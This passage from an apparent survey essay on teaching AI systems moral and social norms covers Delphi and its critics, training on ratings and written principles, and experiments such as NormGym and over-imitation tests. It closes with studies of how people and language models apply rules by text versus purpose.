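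The researchers also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 statements of rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with 213 social groups. They counted every denial of a right as an error. Delphi was wrong in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of those that named a group by its wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right to" to "should have the right to", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people rather than judgements about how it should treat them.

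Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It judged that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also judged that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Its annotators were mostly white, educated Americans, which would explain such a gap.

### Whether verdicts should be the target

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task and consider any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". One of their complaints is that the training data mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant. The first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a concern about health. A woman who had left the church, or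 whose doctor had said one cup was fine, would need to know the reason for the answer to tell whether it still applied to her.

They also doubt that a few words of text can stand in for a situation, citing an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

Talat and colleagues mainly object to treating common opinion as correct. There is nothing to check an average moral opinion against, whereas a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox, which can be remarkably accurate, can be checked by weighing the ox. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, and in some areas most people share it, so a model trained on local judgements could learn the prejudice and score very well. Talat and colleagues argue that moral views improve through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can debate a model's verdict or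 hold the model responsible for it. They add that calling Delphi descriptive doesn't help, because outputting "it's wrong" tells someone what to do.

Jiang and colleagues say that they released Delphi's judgements without necessarily endorsing them. They also argue that learning from many people limits the influence of their own values, which would be much greater if they had to choose the principles, though they accept that complete neutrality may not be possible. They cite findings by experimental philosophers that intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups as evidence that ordinary judgements are reliable enough to learn from. Hooker and Kim argued the opposite, citing findings from the same field that irrelevant details sway people's intuitions. These findings are compatible, because the same irrelevant details may sway different groups. A model trained on their verdicts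 would then learn to be swayed too.

Jiang and colleagues largely agree with their critics about shared prejudice. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 that people's moral principles could be discovered by studying their judgements about many cases, but he later concluded that principles of justice must also correct those judgements. The team accepts this and tried two kinds of correction. In the first, they gave Delphi extra training on questions it had got wrong in public, using new judgements from crowd workers, which cut its errors on the rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the second, a program breaks a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, collects verdicts on the parts from Delphi and from ten written principles, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. People can inspect that chain of verdicts, which partly provides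 the transparency that Talat and colleagues want.

Talat and colleagues are right that a prediction can become a prescription. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi's predictions to decide which sentences a story-writing program would keep. The critics' alternative is less convincing. They propose safety features that, like seat belts, protect people without any grasp of ethics. A seat belt has a single function, but an assistant that takes open-ended requests can't avoid treating some as acceptable and others as not, so its developers need some source for that judgement.

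### Ratings of answers

Most assistants get part of it from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out what the ideal result of this process looks like:

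π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The probability of giving answer y to prompt x is proportional to the answer's original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r. The number β sets how much weight training gives to reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original probabilities.

Suppose an adult son asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near his parents. The model starts out equally likely to recommend either, and raters slightly prefer the job, so that answer scores 0.1 higher. After training, the model will recommend the job about 52% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 10, and more than 99% if β is 50. Strong training on ratings can therefore turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, whereas Talat and colleagues worried about a model that gives the average opinion.

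A strong default wouldn't matter much if the son could explain that his family puts its collective interests first and get advice on that basis. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models keep this flexibility. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three language models towards one side or the other of six such pairs, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

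Models trained directly on the chosen answers soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Training on preferences had similar effects. In most failures, the models could no longer recognize which answer expressed the other value. In a small share, they recognized the right answer but didn't give it. Further training on only recognition questions restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default choice of the trained side mostly unchanged.

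This experiment doesn't show how much flexibility any deployed model has lost, because its training was deliberately one-sided and developers of real assistants combine many objectives. It does suggest that ratings from one population can weaken a model's ability to predict other people's answers, as well as distort its own opinions. A model that can no longer tell which answer a collectivist would give will have trouble working out the norms of a collectivist family, even if the son describes them clearly.

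### Principles and the reasons for them

Ratings also leave it unclear what the raters liked about an answer. Developers can be more explicit by writing down principles and training a model on them. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its comparisons replace human ratings of harmfulness. People can read and dispute the principles, which they can't do with a million separate verdicts, but how the network applies them is still hidden in its parameters.

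In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written policies. The model first receives requests together with the relevant policy, and writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy before it answers. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results. The developers keep the highly graded examples, remove the policy from their prompts and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the policy.

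This trains a model on reasoning as well as verdicts, but the reasoning may be thin. "The policy forbids it" explains a refusal about as well as "Mother said so" explains why a boy left the guest towels alone. Both explanations are accurate, but neither helps with a different case, such as the daisies.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives reasons for its guidance, whereas its predecessor was a list of separate principles. Claude models use the constitution to produce training material, such as conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec also contains explanations, along with sample answers that show how its principles apply.

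In its constitution, Anthropic warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule may also teach it a broader attitude. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this does the person no good, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person, and carry that attitude into other conversations. The experiment by Dierking and colleagues gives this worry some support. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about a few topics, and the trained value spread to topics that had been left out and to answers in the models' own words. However, they studied cultural values, not anything like self-protection.

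Whether adding reasons prevents this is a separate question. Moral Stories shows that a model classifies actions better when it is given the relevant norm, but the norm was supplied during testing as well as training. So the result can't show that a model trained on reasons would find the right norm when nobody states it.

In a fair comparison, several copies of a model would get the same requests and approved answers. One copy would get nothing more, a second would also get the rule, and a third would get the rule and the reason for it. A fourth should get an irrelevant reason of the same length, because extra text might help regardless of its content. The test would then use cases where following the rule defeats its purpose, such as a woman who has just come from her therapist and wants help with a eulogy for her father. If only the third copy helps her without sending her back to the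 therapist, the reason has probably made the difference. Asking the copies to explain their answers would be a much weaker test, since training on reasons is bound to make a model better at reciting them.

### Whether imitation can be enough

Talat and colleagues argue that even a perfect Delphi could only mimic the people who supplied its data, as they judged at the time. They see no agency or understanding in a system that has learned to pair texts with judgements. Matching people's verdicts is also weak evidence of moral understanding. On Moral Stories, for example, a model that could tell happy endings from sad ones would have matched the 99% score.

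The opposing view is that people also work by completing patterns. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person as having something like a language model in her brain. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory contains the facts that she is hungry and likes apples. Her brain in effect completes the text that follows "What does Alice do next?" The most likely completion is that she eats the apple, so she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. If the banana is replaced by a plate, she needs no rule against eating plates, because the network already contains the knowledge that people don't eat them.

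For social behaviour, the question is what a certain kind of person does in a certain kind of situation. People follow norms they can state, such as laws, through memory and deliberation. The network learns from experience the norms that people follow but can't state, such as how close to stand to someone. On this account, a child at a dinner party leaves the centrepiece alone because eating it isn't what one does there, not because she has derived this from a principle.

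Leibo and colleagues treat even the weighing of options by their consequences as a habit that people learn to use on certain occasions, and they think people often work out their reasons after acting. As evidence, they cite patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When the right half prompts an action, the left half, which controls speech, immediately produces a plausible but invented reason, which the patient believes.

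These patients show that a person can sincerely give a false reason, but not that ordinary people's reasons are usually false. Some of the other evidence is even less direct. Language models predict activity in the brain's language areas quite well, but the people in those experiments were listening to or reading language, not deciding what to do. Leibo and colleagues claim only that their theory explains what rational-choice theories can explain, and more simply. Human propriety may be nothing more than sufficiently rich imitation, but they haven't established that.

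Even if they are right, Delphi would fall short of what they describe. In their theory, a person who sees someone frown at an action becomes less likely to do it in similar circumstances. Delphi doesn't remember past events, and its verdicts change only when the question changes or its developers retrain it. Their theory is also about what a community treats as appropriate, which may not be right, and they acknowledge that some well-enforced norms do harm. A person who completes her community's patterns perfectly might share its contempt for the Roma, so the objection about prejudice applies to her as much as to a machine.

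Tests that separate a case's wording from its morally important features could settle part of the dispute. If a model changes its verdict when a word is replaced by a synonym, or keeps it when the victim no longer consents, it is probably relying on surface patterns. Delphi did well on tests a little like this, but its training data contained many actions with excuses and aggravating details attached. A more revealing test would be to remove every example in which consent matters from a model's training data, explain to the model why consent matters, and see whether it applies the idea correctly to surgery, boxing and borrowed cars. A system that can only reproduce the verdicts it was trained on should fail. If a model passed, Talat and colleagues' claim that such systems only mimic a population would be hard to maintain for that model, though Leibo and colleagues would presumably describe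 its success as more pattern completion.

People should take the same tests, because a mistake that people also make doesn't show that a machine lacks something they have. Cases where people and models have had similar evidence but respond to it differently would be more informative. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point to one such difference in *Reading the Room*. Children copy a pointless action less often when they have another explanation for it, while language models kept copying a group's pointless habits along with its enforced norm, even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

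## Learning a community's unwritten norms by watching it

To copy selectively, a newcomer needs some idea of why people act as they do. Suppose a woman moves into a block of flats and notices that her neighbours leave by the front door, although the side door is closer to the bus stop. There may be a norm against using the side door, or it may be hard to open. A robot new to the building would face the same puzzle, and its training on moral datasets is unlikely to have covered the block's customs. It would need normative competence, the ability to learn which norms a group enforces from how people behave and what they sanction, and to act on those norms.

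### Inferring a norm from conduct

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe a learner that infers a community's norms using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The learner assumes that everyone around it pursues their own interests while mostly complying with a shared set of norms. If people keep passing up something that would suit them, a norm may be the reason. Because the learner assumes the norms are shared, it can combine observations of people who want quite different things.

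For a single norm, the update is:

P(norm | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | norm) × P(norm)

The newcomer multiplies the probability she gave the norm beforehand by how likely the conduct would be if the norm existed. She does the same for the possibility that there is no norm, then scales the two results so they add up to 1.

Say she starts with a probability of 0.1 that a norm bars the side door. If it does, she expects each person to leave by the front door with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, she expects this with probability only 0.2, because the side door is quicker. She then watches three people leave by the front door:

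```
Norm:      0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0857
No norm:   0.9 × 0.2³  = 0.0072

P(norm | three people) = 0.0857 / (0.0857 + 0.0072) ≈ 0.92
```

The probability of the norm rises to 0.35 after the first person, 0.71 after the second and 0.92 after the third. So far, nobody has told her about the norm, and she hasn't seen anyone break it. If a fourth person then leaves by the side door, the probability falls to 0.43.

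These likelihoods are made up, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner has to calculate its own. It works out how valuable each action would be to another agent if a certain norm held, and assumes that agents tend to choose the more valuable actions. A norm lowers the value of the actions it forbids, so if the norm exists, agents should rarely take them.

Researchers tested a learning agent in a simulated orchard, where agents gain rewards by eating apples and the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One norm forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required the cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner had to pick these five out of 68 possible norms by watching the three agents. It became confident of most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned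 habits by trial and error had needed millions.

The learner missed some real norms and, more often, accepted false ones. One real norm required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do so. The learner often rejected this norm because it was hard to satisfy, and gave it an average probability of 0.4. By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real norms, such as a rule with a slightly different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidence. The learner sometimes inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it never saw them do so, but this was because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

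### What a reprimand adds

The woman in the flats could make a similar mistake if the side door is merely stiff, because people would avoid a stiff door about as much as a forbidden one. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to a norm against using the side door, 0.1 to the door being stiff, and 0.8 to neither. She expects people to use the front door 95% of the time if either of the first two explanations is true. She also expects someone who uses the side door to get a reprimand 60% of the time if there is a norm, and 2% of the time if there isn't, since somebody might still object to the noise.

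| What she has seen | Norm | Stiff door | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Three people use the front door | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| A fourth uses the side door and gets a reprimand | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| A fourth uses the side door and nobody reacts | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The last two rows are alternatives. Watching another hundred people leave by the front door would leave the norm and the stiff door equally likely, because both explanations predict this equally well. A single reprimand would distinguish them, and silence would also help if someone who could have objected was there.

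Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments to see how much a learner could infer from conduct alone. They point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. The evidence is still ambiguous, so a newcomer has to work out which part of someone's conduct caused the reaction. A neighbour who scolds somebody who is wheeling a bicycle through the side door may object to the bicycle or to the use of the door.

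*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its work with inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an older approach in machine learning that infers hidden constraints from the demonstrations of experts who obey them. If a courier always takes a longer route than her job seems to require, the learner looks for a constraint that would make this route the best one available. It could conclude that the side door is off limits without finding out whether a norm forbids using it or the door is just stiff.

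That is enough to reproduce the courier's route but not to understand the community. Strength could let a robot open a stiff door without wronging anyone, but it wouldn't make a forbidden door permissible. A norm also applies to other people, so knowing it helps predict that the neighbours will object when a visitor uses the door. Demonstrations by people who always comply don't show the sanctions that would reveal this.

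### Why experimenters use silly rules

A language model that leaves the centrepiece alone at dinner may have inferred the norm from the guests' behaviour, or it may have learned it from text about dinner parties in its training data. Experimenters distinguish between these explanations by using norms that can't have appeared in the training data and that the model can't guess from what would be useful.

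*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines a silly rule as one that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. A speed limit is an important rule because other people are safer when a driver keeps to it. A dress code is usually a silly rule, although breaking it may cause great offence.

The main example comes from an ethnographic study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep their arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI that learned arrow-making from them might sensibly leave out the steps that don't make an arrow fly better, and would then break the community's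 norms.

The way people treat the one man who does things differently suggests that these are norms and not just habits. His arrows are 2.3 metres long, compared with the usual 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and he uses brightly coloured feathers. People mock him. The mockery is a sanction, but not a perfectly clear one, because he is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. People may laugh at his arrows partly because they already think him odd.

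Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can help a group. In their simulations, members stay in a group only if they expect enough others to punish breaches of the important rules. Silly rules give them more opportunities to see who is willing to punish. When a false alarm made members doubt enforcement, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members. When enforcement had in fact become too weak, these groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Silly rules helped only if following and enforcing them was a small burden, and when members were already sure about enforcement, the rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

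A machine therefore shouldn't ignore silly rules, but it shouldn't treat them as equal to important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that gives all enforced rules the same weight will do well on ordinary days but badly when it can't follow them all. If a fire breaks out near the front door of the flats, a robot helping people leave should put their safety ahead of the norm about the side door.

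Because silly rules are arbitrary, testing machines on them deliberately excludes knowledge that would help in real places. In a real building, people use what they know about other buildings and about what norms are for, and a language model could do the same. A low score therefore shows that a model is bad at learning from conduct and sanctions, but the model might do better where most norms are familiar.

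### NormGym

Li and colleagues built NormGym to measure this kind of learning. A newcomer enters a simulated café on a grid and has to complete two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has six to ten agents, each with its own goals and a shirt in one of three colours. One hidden norm, drawn from a library of 50, applies to everyone. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it gets a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing a goal. Any other agent that breaks the norm gets the same mark, and at least one agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see breaches.

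The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each one, it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze its final statement of the norm and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route to the goals would break the norm. The main measure is joint success, the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without a single breach. These are the results in the café:

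| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | The queue goes one step right, then straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
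| Allocation | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%, and none of four small open models scored above 3.3%. Opus 5's score fell only slightly in the new settings, to 51.3%, so what it had learned wasn't tied to the café's layout.

The tasks were easy for the strongest models. Opus 5 scored 95.7% for completing goals when breaches didn't count. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm roughly doubled its joint success, which suggests that it failed mostly because it hadn't worked out the norm.

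The human figure for each norm is the best result from about four people. Li and colleagues had fifty people try two norms each, from a random selection of 25. Taking the best result is a reasonable way to check that people can solve the tasks, which was the study's aim, but it doesn't show how a typical person would compare with Opus 5, whose score includes its bad attempts too.

Li and colleagues also found that the stronger models' statements of the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. The statements improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after others complied. The people in the study said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

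In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept the rule for more than 50 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without any penalty. It dropped the rule only when it received a penalty the rule couldn't explain. In NormGym, a penalty immediately follows every breach, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the rule.

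The setup may account for some of this. In the prompts Li and colleagues describe, a model read about its own sanctions in text but saw sanctions on others as marks in a picture, which a model may read less reliably. Its memory of ordinary events also went back only ten steps. But at that run's rate, ten steps would have included about 30 moves that contradicted the rule, so a short memory can't be the whole explanation.

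Like the learner in the orchard, Opus 5 inferred too many norms. Its final statements often contained four or more rules. Another model classified 43% of these rules as unfounded, and a further 29% only repeated general instructions for the task. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described how the queue should bend but invented an exit route and some forbidden areas. It still had the best joint success of any model, perhaps because obeying an imaginary prohibition often requires only a detour. In a real café, avoiding half the floor for no reason would look strange and could get in people's way.

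Extra training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which were variants of the same kinds of norm. It did best when trained both to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. With this training, its accuracy at judging moves in a separate test rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but its joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7%. It still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. This was one small model, so the result doesn't show what similar training would do for Opus 5.

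They also trained networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, for a million steps each, with a single norm. The better of two designs reached a joint success of 12.7%. Without penalties, these networks had completed nearly all of their goals in the café. With penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. Waiting breaks few norms, but it hardly counts as competence.

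### Over-imitation

Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence in written conversation. Two experienced agents discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B. The newcomer does much better when it can read the others' reasoning, but they share it only if its messages follow a hidden norm. The study used 48 such norms, including adding a lightning-bolt emoji and writing the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". When the newcomer breaks the norm, it receives the words "No response." and no hint of what it did wrong, much as people who ignore a rude guest seldom tell him why.

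At first, the newcomer only kept a record of its last ten discussions. It did not learn the norms this way, even when Wynn and colleagues replaced the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet. They then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. One version rewrites the message to resemble those of the experienced agents, without stating a rule. Other versions first write down what the norm seems to be, either by studying the experienced agents' messages, by comparing accepted messages with rejected ones, or by inferring what each agent believes about the norm.

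The modules helped a lot. The version that only imitated did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Results also depended heavily on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the modules, while two smaller models averaged about 35%.

Some failures had causes other than failing to infer the norm. Modules followed norms 61% of the time when the norm required one small insertion, but only 17% of the time when it required an exact number of something. A model may know that it should use "true" exactly twice and still lose count. Chance differences in wording also affected the results. With the same module and model, the newcomer learned to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

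Wynn and colleagues then gave the experienced agents habits unrelated to the norm. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one agent happened to write everything in lower case. Copying such habits along with the required behavior is called over-imitation. The newcomer had enough evidence to avoid it, because an agent without the habit also stayed in the conversation.

The modules that followed the norm best also over-imitated most. In one case, the true norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module made up purposes for these features, such as using the lightning bolt to mark paragraphs. Modules that took sanctions into account still over-imitated, but somewhat less.

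Psychologists think children often copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers copied fewer of them when copying had a downside. To test whether language models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. Most combinations of module and model did much worse at both the questions and the norm instead of dropping the habits. Even with Gemma 4 31B, the best model, both measures fell by more than half.

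Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The results fit this conclusion, but the more burdensome habits were also far more conspicuous than the others. A sonnet takes up much of a short message, so a module that identifies what the agents have in common may be more likely to pick it up than a star. Testing equally long habits without a word limit would show how much of the problem came from their prominence and how much from the models' failure to respond to the burden.

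### Why the two experiments disagree

NormGym includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 100% joint success, then gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. In some communities they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. The model stayed at 100% on six of the norms and did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. It never mistook the habit for the norm itself, but in one of the two cases where it did worse, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

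Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek worked on both studies, which define norms in much the same way, so the disagreement probably isn't about what counts as a norm. An obvious difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the 4-billion-parameter newcomer in the debates, and probably more capable than the models in the newcomer's modules. A stronger model may be better at telling a norm from a habit. The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because Li and colleagues tested it only on norms where it had already done perfectly.

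The evidence was also clearer in the café. A red X showed who broke the norm and when, and the newcomer could watch another agent receive one. In the debates, the experienced agents all complied, so the newcomer saw sanctions only for its own messages, and "No response." could have referred to anything in them. Copying was also easier in the debates, where adding an extra star to a message takes almost no effort and doesn't stop the newcomer from following the norm. A newcomer unsure of the norm might therefore reasonably include everything it has seen. In the café, pausing after every move takes twice as long.

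The two studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, while Li and colleagues checked whether the model still succeeded and what it believed the norm to be. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still finish within the 100 steps allowed and count as a complete success. In the communities where everyone left by the same door, the newcomer had its own instructions about which exit to use, so it had little opportunity to copy that habit. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have copied more than its score shows.

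Running the debates with GPT-5.6 Sol and counting what it copies would show how much the choice of model matters. For now, the café result is evidence that, when sanctions are clear, a strong model can usually exclude an irrelevant habit from the norm it infers, but it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't over-imitate.

### When the enforced norm is a bad one

A machine that learned a community's norms perfectly by watching it would learn the unjust ones too. In three of NormGym's communities, agents must sit in separate areas according to shirt colour, and in another, agents from different groups may not occupy a certain zone at the same time. These are silly rules because the colours mean nothing. If the colours stood for race or caste, a newcomer that scored full marks would be segregating itself. It couldn't tell from conduct and sanctions that the norm was unjust, because people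 can punish a breach of an unjust norm as promptly as a breach of any other.

One reply is that knowing a norm doesn't commit anyone to obeying it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework keeps the two apart. In simplified form, an agent values an action that would break a suspected norm as follows:

value = ordinary reward − P(norm) × C

C is the penalty that the agent assigns to breaking the norm. Suppose using the side door saves time worth 1 point, and C is 5. If the probability that the norm exists is 0.92, the expected penalty is 4.6 points, which is more than the time is worth, so the agent takes the front door. If C is 0, the agent still knows that the norm probably exists, but it uses the side door. A designer could therefore build a machine that recognizes segregation, predicts how people will react to a breach, and refuses to take part in it. A reformer also needs to recognize norms,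 since it is hard to argue against a norm without noticing it.

This makes normative competence useful even where the norms are bad, but it leaves open how to set C. To set C, the machine needs another source of moral judgement, such as principles, the reasons behind them, or objections from people the norm harms. In their experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a high penalty for breaking any norm it believed existed. They acknowledge that such penalties can help keep inefficient or even harmful norms in place.

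A machine that follows a norm it has inferred also changes the evidence that others learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms and let them try out possible ones. The learners came to share a set of norms without any sanctions, and many of those norms were useless. In the block of flats, three delivery robots could similarly avoid the side door because each has wrongly inferred a norm. The next newcomer would see three departures by the front door and put the probability of a norm at 0.92, even if no resident has ever minded which door people use.

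## Applying a written rule by its purpose

If the side door had a sign, the next newcomer would know whether the residents object to people using the door. She would still have to decide whether the sign applies in cases such as a fire. Legal philosophers have debated this problem since 1958 using an imaginary rule for a public park.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic alone can't settle a case in the penumbra, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding it, and a good decision depends partly on what the law ought to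 be. Hart thought people could apply the rule to core cases without judging what the law ought to be.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that people look for the objective of a whole provision, not the standard meaning of a single word in it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but keeping it out would be silly if the rule exists to protect people from traffic. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding what it is supposed to achieve. Schauer points out that this purpose is the one a reasonable person would see in the rule, which may differ from what its writers had in mind.

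One reason to keep to the text anyway is predictability. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The court decided it wasn't, because a criminal law should warn people in ordinary language about what it forbids. Stealing an aeroplane does at least as much harm as stealing a car, so a court guided only by the law's purpose could easily have decided that the law covered aeroplanes.

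The text of a rule also limits the power of whoever interprets it. The park rule could exist to protect safety, quiet, clean air or the grass, and a keeper who dislikes cyclists can choose whichever purpose excludes them. A machine that reads rules by their purposes can choose in the same way, and its developers may not notice how it does so.

But purpose can also limit an interpreter. Schauer notes that in doubtful cases Fuller's approach is, at least in theory, more constraining than Hart's. Hart would let a judge decide whether a rule covers roller skates much as a legislator would, by weighing whatever seems relevant, whereas Fuller would have the judge ask only what serves the rule's purpose.

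### Separating text from purpose

Hart and Fuller disagreed about how judges should read rules. How people and machines actually read them is hard to tell from ordinary cases, because conduct that breaks a rule's text usually defeats its purpose as well. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories that vary the two independently. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and four guests arrive:

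| | Defeats the purpose | Doesn't defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text | Vicky brings her noisy dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Keeps to the text | Paula brings her squawking parrot | Josh brings a friend to lunch |

Someone who judged by the text alone would say that Vicky and Louis broke the rule. Someone who judged by purpose alone would name Vicky and Paula. Most people fall somewhere in between, and the design shows how far each consideration moves them. If V, L, P and J are the average ratings for the four guests, then:

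```
effect of text    = (V + L)/2 − (P + J)/2
effect of purpose = (V + P)/2 − (L + J)/2
```

Nunes and colleagues used three more rules, against shoes indoors, shooting wild animals, and vehicles in the park. They had 115 people rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each character had broken the rule. Some people read stories that earlier researchers had published, and others read new ones written to match. Language models could have memorized how people respond to the published stories, but the first four models tested couldn't have done this with the new ones, because their training data ended in May 2024 or earlier, before Nunes and colleagues wrote them.

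Breaking the rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new ones. For the four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2), it raised ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the old stories and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference between the two sets of stories, and they can't explain the one they found. The text had slightly less effect in the new stories for people and for every model, which would be unlikely if the models were only reproducing memorized answers.

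Further experiments brought the total to 13 models. In one, Nunes and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions for four newer, mostly small models and sometimes reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

This is good evidence against rote memorization, but it doesn't show that the models can infer a rule's purpose, because every story states it. The new stories also stay close to the old ones, replacing a guide dog with a service dog and a monkey with a parrot. A harder test would keep the same guests but change the rule's purpose. If the restaurant banned dogs because the chef was dangerously allergic to them, Louis's quiet dog would defeat the purpose but Paula's parrot wouldn't. A model that still ruled out the parrot would be relying on the familiar version of the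 story.

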